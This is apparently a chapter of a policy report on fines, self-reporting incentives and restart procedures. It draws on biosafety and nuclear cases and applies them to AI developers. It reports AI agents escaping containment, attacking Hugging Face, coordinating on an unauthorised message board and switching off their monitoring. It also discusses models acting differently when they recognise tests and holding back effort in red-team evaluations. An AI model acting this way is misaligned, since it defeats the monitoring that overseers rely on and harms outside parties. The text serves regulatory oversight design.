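HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive* lists 11 settlements from 2004 to 2007. Nine were between $12,000 and $50,000. The two larger ones involved people who could have unexpectedly encountered a live agent: the Maryland spores, which press reports at the time overlooked, and the University of California's $450,000 anthrax shipment. Penalties were far smaller for missing registrations, weak plans and some unauthorised transfers. A Missouri company paid $25,000 after sending an agent to a university that was not registered to hold it, and a Colorado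 research centre paid $20,000 for an unauthorised transfer. The sums therefore fit the rules only loosely, since the rules treat both unauthorised access and exposure as aggravating circumstances.

Texas A&M's $1 million settlement in 2008 doesn't seem to have set a new standard, although the university's president expected it to. The inspector general published at least 11 more settlements between 2009 and 2022, and the largest was for $250,000. The median was $50,000 both in the 11 cases before Texas A&M's and in the 11 after it, so inflation has made the typical penalty smaller in real terms. $50,000 is now about 6% of the maximum penalty for a single violation.

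The notices rarely explain how the sum was set. HHS OIG's *Michigan Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) records a payment of $55,000 on 14 August 2017, and its *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) records one of $250,000 the next day, for an allegation in almost identical words. Perhaps the person in Utah had access for longer, or inspectors had warned that laboratory before, or the Michigan laboratory was short of money. A laboratory director can learn from these notices only that a lapse in access control may cost anywhere from $55,000 to $250,000. The lower end may be lower still, since the case in HHS OIG's *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000* (2022) involved two people, though the notice does not describe either as legally barred.

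### How much is a voluntary report worth?

Two 2009 settlements on the inspector general's list for 2008 to 2011 are the best evidence that self-reporting can lower the penalty in a select agent case. A Wisconsin university reported its own unauthorised experiments to the CDC, cooperated fully and paid $40,000. A Missouri company paid $110,000 after sending the CDC documents indicating that two transfers had not yet happened, when it already had the agents. The violations were different, so honesty may not explain the whole difference in penalties.

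In one research-grant case, the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, disclosed that one of its scientists had misspent federal money. It refunded $1.07 million and paid a penalty of almost $400,000 (Report on Research Compliance, 2021). The total was about 1.4 times the refund, whereas the usual starting point is double. Officials presented the case as proof that self-disclosure is worthwhile, although the university took nearly four years to reach the settlement after first noticing the irregularities.

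Concealment, however, has sometimes cost no more than an ordinary violation. The laboratory in HHS OIG's *Florida Laboratory Agreed to Pay $50,000* (2014) paid exactly the median, although its case included a failure to tell the CDC or the police that an agent was missing. The university in HHS OIG's *Arizona Research University Agreed to Pay $165,000* (2014) paid more than three times as much for poor records and containment, with no allegation that it had hidden anything. Whatever explains the difference, a laboratory that read both notices would have no reason to expect a larger penalty for concealment.

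### Why both sides settle, and what the public loses

A settlement gives the inspector general a certain result without a hearing, where the laboratory could contest every violation and how officials counted them. The laboratory avoids an official finding against it and the risk of a much larger penalty. It may also hope, as Texas A&M did, that settling will end a suspension sooner. Everyone on the inspector general's two archived lists, including Texas A&M, denied liability, and none of the cases produced a judgment.

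A settlement brings in money for the public but doesn't establish the facts, so anyone harmed by the incident has to prove them from the beginning. Because no hearing officer has had to rule on these cases, they have produced no decision on what counts as one violation. Outsiders also don't learn how the parties reached the figure. Texas A&M's president declined to explain the $1 million when reporters asked about it.

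American judges have disagreed about whether a settlement needs proven or admitted facts. In 2011 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, refused to approve a $285 million settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission and Citigroup because, without such facts, he could not tell whether it served the public. An appeal court overturned his decision in 2014 because it saw a settlement as a practical compromise and held that a judge should not require an admission to approve one. That view is sensible where the main aim is to recover money, but it is weaker for a safety incident, where other laboratories or developers need the facts to avoid repeating it.

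Denials in a settlement can also make it harder to increase the penalty if the organisation offends again. Under the general rule, a past offence aggravates a new one if the organisation "was held liable", and a laboratory that settled while denying everything can argue that it was not. The select agent rules largely avoid this problem because they also count earlier inspection findings. The penalty provisions of the New York and Illinois AI laws set a higher maximum after a first violation but have no such safeguard. An attorney general who settles a first case under either law should include a term in the agreement that the case will count as a first violation.

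A regulator can settle without requiring the organisation to admit that it broke the law, but still insist on an agreed statement of facts that describes what happened and when the organisation knew. Companies will resist this if victims are likely to sue, so the regulator may have to accept a smaller penalty in return. If the incident is of an unfamiliar kind, the statement is probably worth more than the money given up.

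### The ceilings for AI developers

| Law | Maximum | Who seeks or imposes it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general, in court | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general, in court | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney general | From 1 January 2027 |
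| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Since 2 August 2026 |

The American laws punish developers for breaching specific duties, not for an incident itself. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer in California is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own safety framework. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* has almost the same list for New York. The original RAISE Act let the attorney general seek an injunction, but Section 1427 provides only for a civil penalty, so that power appears to be gone. Section 1427 also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else caused the harm. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the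 Illinois penalties follow New York's and that the Illinois ban on false statements has a good-faith exception.

Lawmakers in California and New York originally proposed much higher ceilings. An earlier Californian bill capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If the computing power cost $500 million, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million. SB 53 began with a maximum of $10 million. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the amendment that lowered it and another that narrowed some reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm. With both amendments, the state can punish fewer events and collect less for each. New York cut its ceilings from $10 million and $30 million to match California's,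 as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

The EU's ceiling on fines is a percentage of the developer's turnover in the previous financial year, so it rises with the size of the company. For a company whose sales double or triple every year, the ceiling is a considerably smaller share of current sales. The Commission may fine a developer that deliberately or negligently breaks its duties under the Act, withholds information, refuses access for an evaluation or disobeys a request under Article 93. It must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the developer has made, including under the code of practice.

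### Three sums, for illustration

One way to judge the size of a fine is to compare it with the company's revenue. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was close to $70 billion a year, a figure OpenAI has not confirmed. If it is right, the company takes in about $133,000 a minute, so SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about seven and a half minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million equals about 23 minutes. A fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days' revenue for any company, or $2.1 billion for one with annual revenue of $70 billion.

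The second shows how the way violations are counted affects the penalty. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities under its Unfair Competition Law. The totals below are for one entity and would double if both were liable. The figures for agents and messages come from the independent report on the breach, which Perez summarises. The figure for actions comes from Hugging Face's investigators.

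| What counts as one violation | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each recorded action by the agents at Hugging Face | 17,600 | $44 million |
| Each message on the agents' unauthorised message board | 70,000 | $175 million |

The last three rows concern a single incident. A judge is unlikely to accept the count of messages in the last one, because messages between OpenAI's own agents did not by themselves affect outsiders. Counting actions is more plausible, though many of the 17,600 were presumably trivial steps in one intrusion. The state may do better with its claim that OpenAI misled the public. In a 1973 case about door-to-door sales of encyclopaedias, California's Supreme Court held that the number of violations depends on how many people heard the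 misrepresentation. In 2022 a Californian appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. So a very low rate per violation can still produce a large total. Neither side can predict the total within a factor of several hundred, which makes it harder to agree on a settlement.

The third estimates what a stop can cost. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, or about $129 million a day. Over the 18 days of the Fable 5 order, that comes to $2.3 billion. This is an upper bound on the revenue at risk, and the company certainly lost far less, because its other models stayed on sale and Fable 5 had been available for only three days. If the two models would have brought in a fifth of revenue, about $460 million would have been at risk, which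 is 460 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a violation. As with Cruise and Texas A&M, the stop was potentially a much heavier sanction than any fine.

### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A fine deters an organisation that cares only about money if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the breach.

If a developer would save $20 million by leaving its test runs unmonitored and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty must exceed $80 million to deter the breach. At the same odds, a maximum penalty of $1 million deters only breaches that save less than $250,000. The saving from weak monitoring can be large, given OpenAI's estimate that its new system added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

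Managers do not always make this calculation. Many safety failures happen because nobody noticed a risk, and a company may fear bad publicity or losing staff as well as the penalty. The formula still shows that a regulator can make up for a low maximum penalty by detecting more violations, and that a high maximum achieves little if nobody expects to be caught.

A more serious weakness appears when the regulator relies on the offender for information, because the company then controls how likely it is to be caught. Suppose a developer breaks its own framework and an incident follows. Under SB 53, it risks a $1 million penalty for the breach if it reports the incident. If it conceals the incident, it risks $2 million, because it can also be penalized for failing to report. But if the state has a one-in-ten chance of finding out, the expected penalty for concealment is $200,000, a fifth of what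 the developer risks by reporting. New York's higher maximum for a later violation would raise the expected penalty to $400,000 at most.

In this example, a purely self-interested company would report only if the penalty after concealment exceeded $10 million. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that a regulator can instead charge those who come forward slightly less than the penalty they would expect if they stayed silent. This preserves deterrence and saves the cost of investigating them. Either way, legislators need a large gap between the penalties for reported and concealed incidents. The Californian list sets the same maximum penalty for an unreported incident as for a missing document.

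The other remedy is to gather information without the company's help. HHS OIG's *Summary Report on Select Agent Security at Universities* found that at least half of the audited universities holding select agents had inadequate procedures for identifying people legally barred from access. A university with that weakness could hardly have reported a barred person, because it would not have known about one.

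### What studies of workplaces have found

Laboratory and AI incidents are too rare to show statistically whether fines prevent them. Workplace injuries are common and employers must record them, so they provide better evidence about enforcement in general.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones that inspectors could have chosen but did not. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign of harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival. Random selection makes this unusually strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but the study doesn't separate the effect of the visit from the effect of any fine.

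Haviland and colleagues (2012) tried to separate the effect of penalties from that of inspections, using records from manufacturers in Pennsylvania between 1998 and 2005. After an inspection that led to a penalty, injuries fell by an average of 19% to 24% a year for two years. Inspections without a penalty had no detectable effect. Penalties were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may arise because inspectors fine the workplaces with the most problems to fix. The effect was also absent at workplaces with more than 250 employees, so the result may not apply to large AI companies.

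Publicizing a penalty may improve safety more than how the penalty is set or negotiated. From 2009 the US workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a set amount. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared cases just above and just below that amount, where the violations should have been similar. A press release led other workplaces nearby to comply better and have fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement in compliance.

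The inspector general's notices of select agent settlements do not name the offender. HHS OIG's *Florida Company Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2018), for instance, identifies the defendant only as "a Florida company". There may be a security reason not to reveal where dangerous toxins are kept, but the office gives up most of the publicity that Johnson found effective by withholding names. It could probably name an offender once the material has gone or the repairs are complete, and AI developers have no comparable reason for anonymity.

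### Immunity for people who report: the aviation example

Aviation authorities have gone beyond reducing penalties and let some people who report mistakes avoid punishment entirely. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, controllers and other aviation workers. It was chosen because it cannot punish them. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later discovers the violation another way, it will waive the penalty for someone who reported within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was the person's first in five years. The FAA can still record that a violation took place.

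In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law guaranteeing aviation professionals confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most incidents they reported. In the following year, reports to the country's air traffic control company rose from about 15 to more than 900, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from an aviation industry working group. Nearly all of the increase must have been incidents that people would previously have kept to themselves, because the danger of air traffic did not rise sixtyfold in a year.

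The Danish figures are strong evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports, but much weaker evidence that immunity prevents accidents, because that depends on what the authorities do with the reports. Two features of the American scheme would also limit what AI regulators could copy. It excludes accidents, so it would not cover an incident as serious as the Hugging Face breach, and it protects the individual who made the mistake. An AI law could similarly protect an engineer who reports an escaped agent while leaving the company liable. This would bring in more reports while preserving the company's incentive to prevent escapes.

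### Fining public laboratories and individuals

A fine on a company reduces its profits, but a public university has no shareholders to bear the loss. If the research compliance funds that Texas A&M used would otherwise have paid for training and inspections, the penalty reduced the money available for safety. When a government fines a university that it also funds, taxpayers may both pay the fine and receive it.

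The Commerce Department chose a different remedy for Indiana University in June 2024. The university had sent fruit flies carrying part of the gene for ricin, a poison, to 30 institutions without the required licences, as JD Supra's *BIS Announces Settlement Agreement* (2024) describes. The flies were harmless. The university had to train its administrators and give two presentations about its mistakes, one of them to export control staff from other universities, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department also imposed a one-year ban on exporting certain items but suspended it. These terms cost little and shared the lesson with export control staff elsewhere, who were the most likely to need it.

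They would have been far too mild for Texas A&M. For a serious failure at a public laboratory, a regulator could set a substantial penalty and then cancel part of it if the laboratory spends the same amount on specified repairs and an inspector confirms them. The regulator could still suspend the laboratory, which answers the objection that public institutions would escape real punishment. An AI company with private investors does not have the same claim to leniency.

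Fines on individuals do not come out of the research budget, because the person responsible pays. The maximum fine for select agent violations is half as large for an individual as for an institution. The CDC warns that the worst cases can also lead to prosecution and up to five years in prison. Yet all the published settlements discussed here were with organisations. The penalties in the three American AI laws apply to large developers, not to their staff.

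There are good reasons to limit personal penalties. A technician who expects a fine for a spill is likely to clean it up and say nothing, and few people would volunteer to be a Responsible Official if any colleague's lapse could cost them $435,272. The fines would also fall mostly on the people closest to the accident, rather than on the managers who set the budget and deadlines. These arguments do not apply to someone who falsifies a record, orders staff not to report or lies to an inspector. Personal penalties for that conduct would punish a choice rather than a mistake and make concealment riskier for the people who decide on it.

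## Deciding when work may resume

An organisation can pay its penalty and still be unsafe, so a regulator has to decide separately when stopped work may resume. A sound decision takes six steps:

1. Agree the causes. The organisation explains what failed, including failures of management, and the regulator tests the explanation.
2. List the repairs. Each needs a person responsible and a result that an inspector can check. The list should also show which repairs can wait until after the restart.
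3. Verify the repairs independently, by watching them work as well as by reading documents.
4. Restart in stages, beginning with the work that would do least harm if a repair failed.
5. Watch the resumed work more closely than before the incident.
6. Keep the power to stop it again. A licensing agency already has this power, but other authorities need to write it into a settlement or court order before work resumes.

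The US Army's infectious disease laboratory had to go through this process twice, because its first restart lasted only about five months.

### USAMRIID: a repair that passed its test

The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), at Fort Detrick in Maryland, studies Ebola, plague and other select agents. In May 2018 the steam plant that sterilised its waste failed, as Myers reported in Army Times. USAMRIID paused work on 30 May, and the CDC suspended at least part of its registration on 28 June, according to heavily redacted records that the CDC released. USAMRIID had to list the agents its laboratories had used since 8 June 2015, because a pump was already leaking on that date.

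The day before the suspension, USAMRIID sent the CDC a phased plan for resuming work. In August the CDC told USAMRIID that its answers to the inspectors were inadequate. Inspectors returned in October, and the CDC sent a further report in November. In January 2019 USAMRIID submitted performance tests of a new chemical system for treating its wastewater, including a trial against bacterial spores, which are hard to kill. Its Responsible Official added a signed statement. The CDC judged the tests and statement adequate in early February and apparently lifted the suspension around then.

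The following month, inspectors found a serious gap in the repair. USAMRIID had tested the chemical system before switching it on but had no way to confirm that it still worked as tested. Nobody was checking whether the bleach kept its strength in storage, which could last up to ten days, whether the pump maintained the tested flow, or whether the water contained enough bleach when it left the mixing tanks. The CDC wanted an answer by 1 June. By 19 July, when USAMRIID was still sending responses, the CDC had suspended it again.

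A USAMRIID spokeswoman told Myers that the repair, a chemical system, had also "substantially increased the complexity" of working in the containment laboratories. USAMRIID had changed its rules on protective clothing several times in a year, and inspectors saw staff make more mistakes removing the clothing than on earlier visits. Staff had also propped open a door while moving large amounts of hazardous waste, according to ABC7, a television station that obtained the inspection documents.

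USAMRIID reported breaches of containment on 1 and 11 July 2019. On 12 July the CDC ordered it to stop work in the affected areas until it had investigated the root cause of each breach. On 18 July the CDC suspended USAMRIID's registration.

Before the first restart, the CDC rejected weak answers and sent inspectors back, but the evidence it accepted showed only that the system worked on the day of the test. If a system can drift, the repair has to include continuous measurement, and the regulator should see the measurements before it allows a restart. The regulator should also ask whether staff can follow the new procedures on an ordinary working day.

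### The second restart, one set of studies at a time

In 2019 USAMRIID's spokeswoman said that work would resume when the Army and the CDC were satisfied that the lab could "safely and consistently" meet all standards, according to Britzky's *Army Biowarfare Lab that Tests Ebola and the Plague Failed Safety Inspection*. The lab had not met standards consistently after its first restart.

The CDC inspected the laboratory again in November 2019 and partly lifted the suspension. For the next four months, Army leaders and the CDC reviewed and approved each set of studies separately, according to the U.S. Army (2020). After another site visit, the CDC fully restored the registration in a letter dated 27 March 2020, just over eight months after suspending it.

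If a regulator approves studies one at a time instead of reopening a whole laboratory, only a few experiments are under way if a repair fails, and the regulator can learn from the first studies before it allows riskier ones. Scientists also have a reason to follow the new procedures carefully, since their colleagues are waiting for approval. The main disadvantage is the time this takes. The regulator also gains little if it reads proposals without visiting the laboratory to see how staff carry them out.

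The Army said that employees' health had never been at risk. That is hard to reconcile with the CDC's finding in spring 2019 that someone without a respirator had partly entered a room where colleagues were working on an infected primate, and that this had caused an exposure to select agent aerosols. An organisation that wants to reopen has an incentive to play down its failures, so the regulator should publish its own account.

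### A written restart procedure for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a detailed written procedure for restarting a plant after a serious failure. The procedure, *Oversight of Operating Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition with Performance Problems* (2001), was in place a year before the NRC needed it at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The current version dates from October 2023 and was still in force in August 2026, according to the NRC's *Table of Contents* (2026).

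Under NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0350* (2023), a panel of about nine officials oversees the plant. They come from headquarters and the regional office and include an inspector based at the site. The panel draws up a restart checklist, which gives the following for each problem:

- how much risk it carries and why it is on the list;
- who is responsible for it at the NRC and at the company;
- the state of the repair;
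- the date on which the panel closed the item and the inspection report that supports closing it.

A problem unrelated to the shutdown also goes on the list if it is risky enough. The panel can leave other problems until after the restart, but it has to record its reasons. This keeps the list from growing without limit and lets outsiders see what the plant has yet to fix.

Before recommending a restart, the panel invites NRC staff to raise concerns and holds a public meeting near the plant. The head of the regional office then decides, with the agreement of senior officials at headquarters. Leaving the final decision to someone outside the panel helps, because officials who have worked with a company for months may come to share its optimism.

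Inspectors may watch the startup around the clock. The panel usually stays in place for three to six months afterwards, or longer if necessary. It can end its oversight only when the plant has operated safely and has adequate controls on the problems that led to the shutdown.

All this takes a lot of staff. The NRC expects that having even one plant under this procedure will affect the agency's work in all four regions. Inspectors at the owner's other plants also have to look for neglected equipment, in case the owner is diverting money from those plants to repair the first one.

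### Davis-Besse, 2002 to 2004

The Davis-Besse nuclear power station shut down for refuelling on 16 February 2002. During the work, its owner, FirstEnergy, found that boric acid from the reactor's cooling water had leaked through cracks and corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel. On 13 March the NRC sent the company a letter recording six commitments it had to meet before restarting, according to the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004). The first was to preserve the damaged parts as evidence.

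FirstEnergy gave its technical explanation in April 2002 and later added seven studies of its management, including its quality assurance and engineering. The NRC never became certain of the technical details, but it considered a "plausible" explanation sufficient because FirstEnergy was replacing the whole lid with one from a cancelled plant in Michigan. A regulator can tolerate some doubt about the cause if the repair would work whichever explanation is right. Cutting AI agents off from the internet is such a repair, because it works whatever made them try to leave.

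NRC inspectors also found faults in FirstEnergy's search for further damage. The people examining other equipment for acid corrosion lacked proper training and had no criteria for deciding whether a part was acceptable. The company corrected both faults before the NRC accepted the results.

The panel issued its checklist in August 2002 and revised it three times as it learned more. It tracked the detailed issues in NRC's *Restart Action Matrix* (2004), which was in its fifteenth revision and 47 pages long by 5 March 2004. Entries listed a contact, a plan, a closing date and the document that justified closing the issue.

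The checklist also covered safety culture, the habits and attitudes that determine how an organisation treats safety. FirstEnergy had promised an independent evaluation, which consultants completed in April 2003 (Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, 2003). The NRC also carried out its own inspections. In a letter of 27 February 2004, the NRC (2004) refused to close the item because staff in several important departments had answered some questions in a November survey more negatively than in March.

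The NRC approved the restart ten days later, on 8 March, so it must have closed the item in between. Some weaknesses remained, according to the NRC's (2004) inspection report of 31 March. For example, managers did not always anticipate how staff would take their decisions and remarks, and they had not dealt effectively with complaints about working hours. Ten days is very little time to settle a question about attitudes, but demanding a perfect survey would have been unrealistic, and the NRC also required further checks on safety culture after the restart.

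These checks were part of an order that the panel's chairman recommended along with the restart (Grobe, in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*). FirstEnergy had to obtain an independent assessment every year for five years, covering operations, engineering, safety culture and how it corrected faults. It also had to shut the reactor down partway through the fuel cycle to inspect key parts. The order changed the plant's licence, so the company could not quietly drop these measures later.

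People living nearby could follow much of this. FirstEnergy discussed its progress with the panel at monthly public meetings and had its own restart panel, which included outside experts (FirstEnergy, 2003). In February 2004 it presented its case for restarting at a public meeting. NRC's *0350 Oversight Panel for 2004* (2004) lists further meetings up to December, nine months after the approval.

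The NRC also kept its restart decision separate from punishment, which Texas A&M's president had found hard to do. The NRC approved the restart of Davis-Besse while federal prosecutors were still investigating possible wrongdoing there. It reviewed what investigators had found, saw no need for immediate enforcement and assigned a manager to watch for any safety problems that the investigation might reveal.

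The procedure did less to examine the regulator's own failures. Toledo Blade's *Davis-Besse stirs again* (2004), an editorial in the local newspaper three days after the approval, accepted that FirstEnergy had fixed its problems but doubted that the NRC had fixed its own. It complained that the agency had promoted some of the managers involved. When an authority missed the warning signs before an incident, someone else should review its role.

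### What clean test runs can prove

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues, against critics who say the two fields are too different, that it is useful even to discover that a nuclear measure would not work for AI. For restarts, an AI regulator could copy the panel, the checklist and the public meetings almost unchanged. The technical evidence is harder to copy, because NRC inspectors could check the new reactor lid against an established engineering code and no such code exists for an AI agent.

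The most obvious substitute is a long series of test runs without a failure. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explains that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

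(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a developer running 1,200 agent runs a day could have 12 failures daily. The table shows how many clean runs it would need to support stronger claims.

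| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this still allows at 1,200 runs a day | Time to complete the tests at 1,200 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 12 a day | 6 hours |
| 3,600 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 a day | 3 days |
| 25,200 | 1 in 8,400 | 1 a week | 3 weeks |
| 360,000 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 every 100 days | 300 days |

Showing that failures occur at most once every 100 days takes about 360,000 runs without a failure. The developer could finish sooner by running more tests at once, if it can afford the computing power. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 570,000 runs. If the developer responds to the failure by changing the model or its safeguards, it should restart the count from zero.

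The regulator and the developer have to define a failure before testing begins. Otherwise the developer will be tempted to decide afterwards that an awkward result doesn't count. They also need to know how reliably the monitors detect failures. If monitors detect only one failure in ten, 300 runs with no detected failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 10% instead of 1%.

### Why the real failure rate may be higher

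The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, and tests of AI agents often aren't. Suppose a developer makes its 360,000 runs by repeating 100 tasks 3,600 times each. If failure depends mainly on the task, this is closer to 100 independent trials, which raises the limit to about 3%. Agents can also influence each other, as they did through their message board before the Hugging Face breach, so one failure may lead to hundreds. A regulator should ask how many different tasks the tests included and whether the agents could communicate.

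A restart test should also include many impossible tasks. The agents at OpenAI had mostly discussed tasks that none of its models had ever solved, so a test made up of easy tasks would miss the conditions that caused the breach.

Developers also keep changing their models through further training, new tools and altered instructions, and each change weakens the evidence from earlier runs. USAMRIID had the same difficulty with its chemical system, which may have drifted from the conditions of the original test. A regulator can require the developer to repeat a smaller set of tests after each significant change, but they need to agree in advance on what counts as significant.

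The most troubling possibility is that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If so, clean runs show only how often it fails when it recognises one, and adding more runs does not help. The developer can make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real work, and researchers can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test, but neither method is reliable enough to rule the problem out.

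### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator writes it, and a regulator or independent reviewer looks for flaws in it. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil installations after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

In a safety case for a restart, the main claim might be that an automatic system will stop any agent in a given test environment within a minute of its reaching the open internet. The developer would divide this into smaller claims about network isolation, monitoring and shutdown, and give evidence for each. It should also explain why its previous safeguards failed and why the new argument does not depend on the same mistake.

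Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, describe four kinds of argument that a developer can make:

- the model is not capable of causing the harm;
- controls around the model would prevent the harm;
- the model is trustworthy and would not cause the harm even though it could;
- other AI systems, which are themselves credible, judge it to be safe.

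After a breakout, the developer can hardly argue that its models are incapable of one. If it argues that they are trustworthy, it must rely on tests that the model may detect as tests. If it relies on the judgement of other AI systems, it must prove that those systems are trustworthy. The most promising argument for a restart is therefore usually that the developer's controls are sufficient.

*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) makes such an argument for an agent that a developer runs internally and that might leak data. A red team, whose job is to attack the safeguards, makes a model try to leak the data, and the developer measures whether the controls stop it. This partly avoids the problem of models recognizing tests, because it measures whether the model can succeed rather than whether it chooses to try. OpenAI did something similar during its September pause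 by having agents try to break out. A model could still hold back on purpose, so the red team has to show that it got the model's best effort.

A safety case can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose that an agent causes harm only if it gets through the network isolation and the monitor then misses it. With 3,000 clean trials of the isolation, the limit on its failure rate is 0.1%. With 300 clean trials of the monitor, the limit is 1%. If the two barriers fail independently, they fail together in at most one run in 100,000. It would take 300,000 clean runs of the whole system to show this directly. (The confidence that both limits hold is lower, at least 90%.)

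This saving disappears if one fault can defeat both barriers. OpenAI reported that some of its agents could switch off their monitoring, and an agent that gained control of the network might do so while escaping. Reviewers should look for shared weaknesses, such as a single password or server that both barriers depend on.

Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case could have prevented the accident, but the people who prepared the actual one had already assumed the aircraft was safe. A company that wants to resume work has an even stronger motive to assume that its work is safe. The regulator should choose and pay someone to argue that it isn't.

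The best evidence for a restart would combine these methods. The safety case would show what must be true for the work to be safe, test runs would support its claims, and a checklist would record who had confirmed each one. The developer could then resume in stages, first with no internet access, as OpenAI did in October, then with access to a few approved sites, and later with normal access. Each stage would produce more runs to count, but they would be weaker evidence about the next stage, because an agent with more access has more ways to fail.

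### How restarts go wrong

Politicians, as well as the organisation itself, can press for work to resume. In March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic, four members of Congress from Maryland announced that USAMRIID could fully resume its suspended work. One of them, Senator Chris Van Hollen, said they had "fought hard" to get it the resources it needed for CDC approval. The suspension had not stopped USAMRIID's work on the coronavirus, which was not a select agent. Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020) reports that neither the CDC nor USAMRIID immediately answered questions about the decision. There is no evidence that the lawmakers influenced the decision, and the CDC had just visited the site. A published checklist would have let the CDC show which repairs justified lifting the suspension.

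A suspended developer usually has a financial reason to restart, and its rivals keep working while it waits. Long suspensions are costly, so a regulator should inspect quickly, but it should not drop a condition because it takes time to meet.

Repairs that exist only on paper are harder to spot. The laboratory that the Federal Select Agent Program suspended in March 2021 had reported retraining its staff after each inventory error, but the errors continued. At USAMRIID, inspectors judged the training by watching video of people at work and found that some had not understood it or were not following it. An AI developer could similarly adopt a policy that requires monitoring but not follow it. Inspectors should ask what share of runs are actually monitored, then set off a test alarm to see who responds.

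Some conditions fail because nobody checks them. For example, METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's patches when the company restarted. Other conditions are too vague to check, like Anthropic's promise to work "diligently" with the government. Each condition should name the person who will check it, the test they will use and the date. If a regulator can't think of a test, it should rewrite the condition.

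Conditions can also last too long. Those for Fable 5 might, since they have no end date. The NRC avoided this at Davis-Besse by requiring independent assessments for five years and ending the panel's oversight only when the plant met set criteria. An AI regulator could also combine a time limit with a test of performance. It should attach long-lasting conditions to the company's test environments and monitoring, because the model that caused the incident may be out of use within a year.

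## Which biosafety tools carry over to AI

Biosafety regulators can order a suspension, check that it is followed and lift it largely because a pathogen is a physical thing with a name and a location. An AI model also has a name, but its location and the harm it might do are much harder to determine. Only some biosafety tools need a single identifiable hazard to work well.

### What makes biosafety enforcement workable

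Select agent enforcement relies on six conditions:

- A listed agent. The law names the organism, so nobody has to prove that it is dangerous before the rules apply.
- A registered place. If inspectors find a select agent in any other room, that is already a breach.
- A countable stock. The Federal Select Agent Program treats an inventory as a serious breach if it is too inaccurate for the laboratory to account for its material. It also expects a full count when a principal investigator leaves.
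- A test for exposure, like the blood tests for Q fever antibodies at Texas A&M.
- Tested decontamination. The laboratory has to follow a validated method of killing the agent, and departing from it is a serious breach.
- Inspectors who know the hazard. They can draw on settled guidance. More than 200 experts contribute to the CDC's biosafety manual, according to *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, a forum post by a self-described non-expert.

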